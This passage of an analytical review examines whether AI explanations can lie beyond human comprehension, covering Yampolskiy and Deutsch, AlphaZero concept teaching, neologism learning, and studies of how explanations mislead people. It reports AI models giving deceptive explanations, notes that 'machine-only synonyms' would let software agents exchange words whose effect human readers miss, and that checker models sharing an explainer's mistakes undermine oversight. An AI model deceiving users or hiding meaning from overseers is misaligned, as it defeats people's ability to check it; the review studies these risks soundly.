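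Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage system that uses a hundred features of each applicant. Reporting all the features and the network's weights would be of little use to the applicant, but reporting only the two most important features would be inaccurate, he says, because the other 98 also contributed. A good explanation would have to be simpler than the whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, which means shortening a message so that the reader can still recover all of it. Since no method can shorten every message, he concludes that some decisions have no such explanation.

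An explanation can leave something out and still be accurate, which the step about accuracy overlooks. In the simple loan model, the lender's letter about missed payments omits 11 of the 12 features but is completely accurate, because it answers a narrower question than how the whole score came about. An explanation needs to include everything about the model only when someone asks for all of it.

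The mathematics of compression is sound. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits, but the number of shorter strings is only

$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1.$$

So no method can give every string a shorter description of its own. Any method shortens fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more.

But the counting argument covers all possible strings, most of which look random. Training gives networks structure, which is why Gross's team could describe much of what their small networks did in a sentence. The argument shows that some possible systems have no explanation much shorter than themselves, but not that any particular AI system is one of them. Yampolskiy considers an AI system that restricts itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that these would not be the best decisions. His objection holds only if the best decisions are among the unexplainable ones, which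 the counting argument doesn't establish.

The argument also applies to machines. Yampolskiy himself says that the problem remains when the recipient is another AI system, and that an exact report would be "just a copy" of the model. He has shown at most that a lossless explanation may be as large as the system it explains. A machine could store and run a copy that a person could not, but only because it has more memory and speed.

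His other arguments don't fill this gap. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats one of them, that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so can't fully understand a mind with many more. But a person can understand a system without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A mechanical odometer with a hundred wheels can show $10^{100}$ different readings, and one with enough wheels can show more readings than a brain has states, yet anyone who knows how each wheel advances the next understands them all.

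Another argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. However, the complete record of a program's run on one input proves what it did on that input. Unprovable statements can concern what a program will do on all inputs, but a machine with the same axioms can't prove them either. Yampolskiy adds that his matching might not preserve meaning. If it doesn't, a result about proofs need not hold for explanations.

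He also compares a superintelligence explaining itself to an adult telling a five-year-old where babies come from, though the child's limitation is temporary, since five-year-olds grow up and learn about reproduction. He suggests that people can't understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require an IQ of 250.

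Yampolskiy promises to show that some decisions will never be explainable, "even in principle". His arguments support only a weaker claim he makes later in the paper, that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if they could theoretically understand them given infinite time.

### Facts with no shorter explanation

The counting argument points to a real limit. Mathematicians measure the complexity of a string $x$ by $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million digits of π, even though they look random. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, $K(x)$ is almost certainly close to a million bits, because any program that prints the record has to contain nearly all of the information in it.

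Suppose someone asks why the tosses came out in exactly this order. Each toss had physical causes, but a list of those would be even longer than the record. A person could only answer with the record itself, and a machine with a trillion times as much memory could do no better. Some features of the record, such as the roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, have short explanations that people can understand. Neither people nor machines have an explanation for the rest, so it is not an example of an explanation beyond human comprehension.

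A short description may also fail to explain. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but a person can't learn from reading them why a particular move is best. Yampolskiy quotes earlier researchers who point out that $K(x)$ measures the amount of information in a string, not how hard the string is to understand.

Explanations that machines could use and people could not are most likely to lie between these extremes. Suppose a theory a billion pages long accounted for a trillion pages of medical records. It would be a thousand times shorter than the data, so it would do more than repeat them, and a machine could use it to predict what will happen to new patients. Nobody could read it in a lifetime. If no shorter theory existed, machines would have an explanation that people lacked, although the obstacle would again be its length.

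It can be hard to tell whether a shorter theory exists. Mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate $K(x)$ for every string $x$. So when people and machines fail to find a short explanation, there may be none, or they may have missed it.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there is any limit in principle. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

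1. If our brains can't understand something, they lack either speed and memory or some ability of a different kind.
2. Computers can make up for a lack of speed and memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
3. Anyone who says that we lack an ability of a different kind is saying that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. He guesses that every true AI would be one too. On this view, an AI system might think faster than people, but it could not have an explanation that they were unable to understand.

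One participant in the discussion objects to the premise about memory, because a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory and a brain is finite. Another answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This is true of storage, but writing more down doesn't increase the number of variables a person can relate in a single step, which seems to be about four.

The premise about the supernatural is weaker. McGinn holds that the property that explains consciousness is entirely natural and belongs to a possible science, but one that people can't grasp. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls Rees's view more scientific than Deutsch's, because natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch thinks a realm that only superhumans could explain would be as arbitrary as the gods of Greek myth.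 That complaint would be fair if McGinn gave no reason for the limit, but he tries to give one.

### Running a program without understanding it

Some of Deutsch's supporters infer universal explanation directly from universal computation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* starts from the idea that a computer program can imitate anything a physical object does, and concludes, "Reality can be computed and therefore explained." This inference needs an argument that whatever can be computed can also be explained.

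Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can carry out any computation that others of its kind can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same rules, so in principle a person could run any neural network by hand. At one multiplication every ten seconds, a network with a trillion weights would take over 300,000 years to produce a single token. Even after doing every step, the person might still have no idea why the network produced that token.

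The philosopher John Searle described a similar case, the Chinese room, in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers outside the room that he knows the language. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch gives the more ordinary example of a child in kindergarten, who could learn the rules for manipulating symbols in logic without knowing what they were for. If she forgot a rule, she couldn't work it out again.

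Such cases also show that, given unlimited time, someone could pass the usual tests of comprehension by running a program by hand without comprehending it. She could predict its output for a new input, answer what-if questions by changing the input and running it again, and teach others by copying out the instructions. To exclude her, the tests need a limit on effort. A person comprehends a system only if she can answer a good range of questions about it with much less work than running it would take. For example, someone who finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to a billion by pairing them up meets this condition, unlike someone who adds them one at a time.

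One defender replies that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. This seems correct for the quoted passages, because Deutsch deals with differences in kind separately. If so, the universality of computers supports only his premise about speed and memory, and his claim that people are universal explainers rests on his rejection of differences in kind. Another participant notes that people could not easily test this claim by looking for exceptions, because nobody can think of something that humans can't think of.

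### A theory with 10,000 parts

Suppose an AI system discovers a correct theory of why some people develop a certain disease. The theory has 10,000 interacting parts, each describing how one factor depends on others. A biologist can understand any one part in an hour, and all of them in about five working years. But there are about 50 million pairs of parts, and at a minute per pair she would need over 400 more working years to consider how each pair interacts. Five hundred biologists could divide up the parts and pairs and finish in under a year.

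None of these writers discusses this example, but their views suggest different answers to whether anyone comprehends the theory.

| | One biologist | The group |
|---|---|---|
| McGinn | Perhaps, as she can form every concept in it | Not considered |
| Boudry and colleagues | Not in full | Yes |
| Humphreys | No, if she can't know every relevant step | Only if its members know every relevant step between them |
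| Yampolskiy | No, if a complete account is too much for any human | His definition refers to individual humans |
| Deutsch | Yes, with computers and enough time | Yes |

McGinn's answer is uncertain because he defines closure by which concepts a mind can form, and the biologist can form all the concepts involved. But he also writes that people could not grasp a theory that exceeded their finite cognitive capacities, and this theory might. Boudry and colleagues have the clearest answer for the group. They say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considers it a prejudice that only individuals can understand things.

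All of these writers could agree that the group can predict who will fall ill, answer what-if questions by passing results between members, and train replacements. They could also agree that no member sees how all the parts fit together. If they still disagree about whether the group comprehends the theory, their disagreement is about what "comprehend" means.

Other questions, such as how the parts interact, don't depend on the word. The parts might fall into 100 clusters of 100, with each cluster affecting the others only through a single number. One biologist could then learn how the 100 numbers are related, consult the specialists when she needs details, and explain in outline why a patient became ill. Large scientific projects often work like this.

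But if every prediction depends on all 10,000 parts and no summary can replace them, the biologists can only pass numbers to one another until an answer comes out, which is running a program by hand. Given the limit on effort, they don't comprehend the theory even as a group. A machine that can only run the theory doesn't comprehend it either. A machine would comprehend something the group doesn't if it could relate many more parts in one step and so find shortcuts that the biologists miss.

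People who divide up a theory may also miss what its parts imply together. Suppose five biologists who have never met each know one part of a theory, and an unexpected danger arises when the five parts combine. The group could work out the danger once somebody asked the right question, but nobody may ever think to ask it. A mind that held all five parts could notice the danger by itself.

The disagreement becomes substantive if one of the 10,000 parts is changed to require a concept that no human can form. Dividing the work no longer helps, because nobody can take on that part. Deutsch would deny that such a part could exist. Boudry and colleagues would ask for proof that no tool or analogy could help, and they could add that the group might still use the part as a formula, as physicists use quantum mechanics. McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness requires a concept of this kind,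 but he hasn't convinced his critics.

Machines could provide a new kind of evidence about whether some concepts are beyond human comprehension. If a machine successfully used a concept that people had no word for, researchers could try to teach them the concept, as some have done with chess. Success would prove that people can form that concept, while failure would be much weaker evidence that they can't, since a better teacher might still succeed.

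## Can people be taught concepts that machines discovered?

Chess suits such experiments because programs play it far better than any person and can mark a student's answers. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its activations still contain close counterparts of many human chess concepts. Several of the same researchers then searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

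### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents a concept as a list of numbers $v$, one for each activation in a layer of AlphaZero's network. Multiplying each activation by its number in $v$ and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a chess position shows the concept.

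Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it rated best, compared it with worse ones from the same position, and looked for a concept that could account for the choice. They did this by solving

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the best continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is those after $t$ moves of a worse one. The concept must be at least as strong at every step of the best continuation as at the same step of the worse one. Minimising the total size of the numbers in $v$ makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on few activations. A list containing only zeros would also meet the condition, so the search has to exclude it. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by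 avoiding something.

The researchers concentrated on two layers of AlphaZero's network where positions from its own games varied in more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. The researchers also started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because a concept that distinguishes the two versions probably emerged late in training.

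Many of the resulting lists describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions. It trained on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Students learned faster from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

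The researchers then tested for novelty by rebuilding each $v$ from patterns common in human games and from patterns common in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both tests.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each looked for the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and worked on new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

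| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

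Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its evidence has clear weaknesses. They describe no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, although they made that comparison for the student networks. The players may have learned only to look for strange, slow moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves.

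The reported standard error also seems too small. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. For whole-number changes in that pattern, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but it is less certain than reported.

### What the grandmasters learned

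Solving new puzzles is only one test of comprehension. The grandmasters did not have to answer what-if questions about a concept or teach it to anyone else, so they may have acquired a skill without an explanation. The researchers couldn't fully explain the concepts themselves, and they admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles they discuss in detail have in common.

The concepts also seem to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Learning to combine them is impressive, but it hardly tests McGinn's claim that there are concepts human minds can't form.

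*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, concluded that AlphaZero's new knowledge is ultimately within human grasp. The experiment supports this only for some of the concepts that passed the filters. Many of the 97.6% that were filtered out were probably useless or already familiar, but some may have been valuable and too hard for the student network. The student was an earlier AlphaZero, not a model of a human learner, so people might have learned those concepts easily or failed to learn them too. Teaching people a sample of useful concepts that the student couldn't learn would be a better test of human limits.

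Other evidence suggests that chess networks compute much that people have no name for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts that people could learn, or may store familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method missed.

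### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players but does not come from a controlled experiment. AlphaGo, another DeepMind system, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change in the quality of professional play after AlphaGo appeared. Players improved, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game, once open-source Go programs and analysis tools became available. The paper concludes that access to the AI's reasoning process mattered. But these tools mostly show recommended moves, likely continuations and estimated chances of winning, so players still had to work out the reasons for themselves.

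According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off, with younger players gaining more. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

To test whether players had improved by memorising the programs' moves, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) excluded every human move that matched the program's best move. The remaining moves also improved sharply, which suggests that players learned something more general. They could still have memorised good moves that weren't the program's first choice.

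People have learned only part of what these systems can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version, while no person has exceeded 3,900. Under the usual rating formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their moves in English. These explanations might help people learn more, even if they don't describe how the model chose them.

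### Passing on a machine's strategy

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people can pass on what they learn from a machine. In the experiment, 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because this opened links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

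The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines already trained on 1,000 networks. Later players chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, watched that player's moves and recorded their own for the next generation. They could see each candidate's score but not whether it was a machine.

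In the all-human populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine it survived to the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing. The mixed populations' lead over the all-human ones fell from about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines to about 229 points three generations later.

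This experiment has the comparison group that the chess study lacks, and it tests whether people can teach others what they learned. But the strategy fits in one short sentence. People rarely found it, yet they could easily understand it once they saw it, so people can comprehend some explanations that they wouldn't discover for themselves.

### When explanations don't help

In 1988 Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner improves its own predictions. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can teach it to people, who then perform better themselves. Researchers now measure this by

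$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h,$$

where $\tau_{ex}$ is the average performance on new problems of people who studied a machine's explanations, and $\tau_h$ is that of a similar group who only studied examples. The measure resembles Weller's gain, but the comparison group gets a chance to learn without the machine's help.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), some machine explanations made people learning simple two-player games significantly better than people who learned alone, and others made them significantly worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) presents the conjecture that an explanation does harm if learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can handle, and doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem with simpler knowledge.

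In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested explanations written by language models. Participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities, ideally half of them. They then tried to apply the method to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list. Three language models, two of which also wrote explanations for the study, had rated explanations of this kind above handwritten ones from earlier studies. In the trial, participants given the language models' explanations did no better than those who learned alone. Short explanations by human experts helped only the participants who had started out stronger.

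The trial was exploratory, and its subject is well within human comprehension. If people don't benefit from an explanation of something this simple, their failure to learn a harder machine concept could also be due to poor teaching.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters in Schut's study learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Chess players normally discuss games with words such as "fork" and "pin", and their conversations would be much longer without these words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people similarly need new words, or neologisms, to discuss the concepts that machines use.

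A useful word has to be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would remind people that a machine's concept may differ from the human one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". That name could lead people to assume that the network's concept of sentiment is the same as theirs.

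Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept with existing words if they take enough time, but reply that missing words are still a practical limit because long descriptions are hard to use and combine. For example, people can combine the word "house" with other words to form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which they couldn't do with a paragraph describing a house.

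People also have to learn what a new word means. The readers of Lage's alien rules were slower when a recurring condition had an unfamiliar name. Hewitt and colleagues add that a concept must be close enough to what the learner already knows. This idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that learners can do with help but not alone. Schut and colleagues chose world champions as learners because AlphaZero's concepts were most likely to fall within the champions' zone.

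### Teaching a word to a model

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that token's embedding. Each training example has a question that ends with a request to give "a {neologism} answer", with the new word in place of "{neologism}". The question is paired with an answer that shows the intended concept and an ordinary answer for the model to avoid.

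The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant. After training on wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although it had never seen a definition of the word. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt instead of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. If $s_0$ is the model's usual score for a concept, $s_d$ its score with the description and $s_t$ the score of the training examples, the share of the gap closed is

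$$\frac{s_d - s_0}{s_t - s_0}.$$

The table gives this share as a percentage. A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to 12 questions about the word.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short text | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
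| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Descriptions often worked nearly as well as the word itself, but the description for frequent use of "like" mostly failed. As with the student-model tests, a high score in plug-in evaluation doesn't mean a person would understand the description.

### Machine-only synonyms

In an informal experiment, the researchers trained a word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

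Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they steer a model even though they seem to people unrelated to the concept. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced more flattery. Two software agents could therefore exchange an ordinary English word that affects them in a way a human reader wouldn't expect.

Some of the examples may reflect where training began more than what the new word came to mean. Each new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding, "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. The word for short text had the synonyms "exact" and "precise", and the word for frequent use of "like" had "solitary" and "lone". "Lack" is a better example, though people might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. The paper reports no test of what people would guess.

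People chose and defined most of the concepts in these experiments. The closest to a machine's own concept was a new word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma therefore learned something about how another model ranks answers, but the experiment didn't teach this to a person.

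Later work has extended the method. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a model asked about a neologism sometimes invents more new words. The original method let the model read a neologism but not write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that the model uses for output, which is a step towards words that people and models could both use in conversation.

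### A model that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model works out what its user knows and misunderstands, then uses this to help the user understand the model over several turns of conversation. It can offer help without being asked.

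One hypothetical example is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional plans. It would then introduce a concept under a new name, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer the player's questions. Researchers could test the player by asking whether the concept applies to new positions, or check whether the player's rating rises.

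Kim and colleagues warn that such teaching is hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that this makes results hard to reproduce and their causes hard to isolate. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. In Ai's trial, however, language models' ratings of explanations did not predict what people learned. This is a reason for caution, although rating an explanation is a different task from imitating a student.

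The proposal also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model could mislead its user or leave out important behaviour. They suggest questioning such a model while researchers alter its activations, so that its answers have to fit what they observe. Even an honest model may be unable to explain its own behaviour accurately.

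### Beyond board games

Schut's method relied on conditions that other fields may not provide. AlphaZero could supply many example positions with solutions, so the researchers could mark every answer immediately. A new concept in medicine might have few clear examples, and doctors might need years to find out whether it helped patients. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because evaluation is easier there than in science or medicine.

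Brinkmann and colleagues contrast the Go programs with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They class it as a discovery that people can't learn, because biologists use its predictions but these haven't yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. This evidence doesn't show that people can't learn AlphaFold's concepts, since the paper describes no attempt to extract and teach them the way Schut's team did with AlphaZero's.

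*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a direct test of whether an AI system can teach scientists something new. After the teaching, the scientists would have to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that had been beyond them. A comparison group with the same time and data but no AI teacher would show how much the teaching contributed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn from AI.

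Chess is also easier to teach by example because the learner can see a whole position at once. A board holds at most 32 pieces, and grandmasters have spent decades learning to recognise patterns among them. A biologist can't take in an example with thousands of interacting genes in the same way, so teaching by example might fail even if she could understand the concept.

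## What goes wrong when people cannot check an explanation?

People may have to act on explanations that use a machine's concept even if nobody manages to teach them that concept. A patient might accept a treatment because an AI system's reasons for it sound right, or a company might release a model because another model detected no faults in it. Either decision can turn out well even if they don't understand the explanation. But if the explanation is wrong, the patient or company may not find out until the treatment or the model fails.

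### Do people accept any reason?

The best-known evidence that people accept reasons without examining them is the library copier experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which a researcher asked to go ahead of the person at the copier. Weller uses the experiment as a warning about AI systems, but he gives only half of the results, those for small favours. The study counted a favour as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the researcher had more.

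| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically when agreeing takes little effort and start to think when it takes more.

Even the result for small favours is uncertain, because each group had only 15 or 16 people and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combined small and large favours and found success rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason adds 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily account for the difference. Valerie Folkes's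 partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), used different wording and did not reproduce the original result. People complied less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they evidently paid attention to the content of the reason.

### Deceptive explanations

Larger experiments with AI systems provide better evidence. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the others saw the label with an explanation. The feedback was sometimes deceptive.

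OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The table shows how far deceptive feedback moved the ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
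| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong label, and adding the explanation increased the label's effect by 40% to 50%. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably harder to mislead. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely than others to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

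Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive than the truth, because someone who has already rated a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison.

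Participants did resist some bad explanations. Their belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reasons did not support the label. People can check whether a conclusion follows from its reasons even if they don't know whether the reasons are true. This check does not protect them from an explanation whose logic is valid but whose facts are false.

An earlier version of the study, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also included trivia. One example is the statement "The black box in a plane is black", which the paper lists as true. It labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can see it better after a crash. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so the researchers seem to have swapped the honest and deceptive explanations, although their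 procedure required each of them to check the facts independently. The mistake doesn't affect the results for headlines, but it shows that even people who are looking for false explanations can miss one.

### Explanations of honest mistakes

An explanation can mislead people without anyone intending it to. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to a different one suggested by an AI system. With written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded these people but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among people with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

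In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants were unlikely to solve. They gave high-school graduates questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the study's accuracy rates.

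| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. These results are more favorable to traces than the study's conclusion, which is that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. False trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. Each condition had only 25 participants, so differences of a few points mean little.

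Even in the two best conditions, participants judged only 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had studied the subjects at school and had money at stake, but they could not solve the problems themselves, and the explanations did little to make up for that.

### Who benefits from an explanation?

Weller distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. He lists eight purposes of transparency and thinks six of them, including helping developers find faults and helping people challenge a decision, broadly benefit society as long as the explanations are faithful. The other two are making users comfortable enough to keep using a product and leading them to do something, such as buy a recommended item. In both cases, the user is the audience, but the company that deploys the system benefits.

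The lender's letter is faithful, but it could serve either the lender or the applicant. The lender might mention missed payments because applicants seldom dispute them, and leave out another cause that would invite awkward questions. The applicant would receive the same letter if the lender had mentioned missed payments to help her, and she has no way to find out which reason the lender had.

This kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and Danry and colleagues point out that this can favour answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. If users can't check explanations, they will rate the convincing ones higher, and training will produce more of them.

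### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Another model could check explanations that people can't, but this works only if its mistakes differ from the explainer's. If 10 of every 100 explanations are wrong, a checker that misses a tenth of errors at random lets through one of the 10 on average. If the checker makes all the same mistakes as the explainer, it lets through all 10, and its approval makes people more confident in them.

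Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from models whose mistakes are unrelated:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

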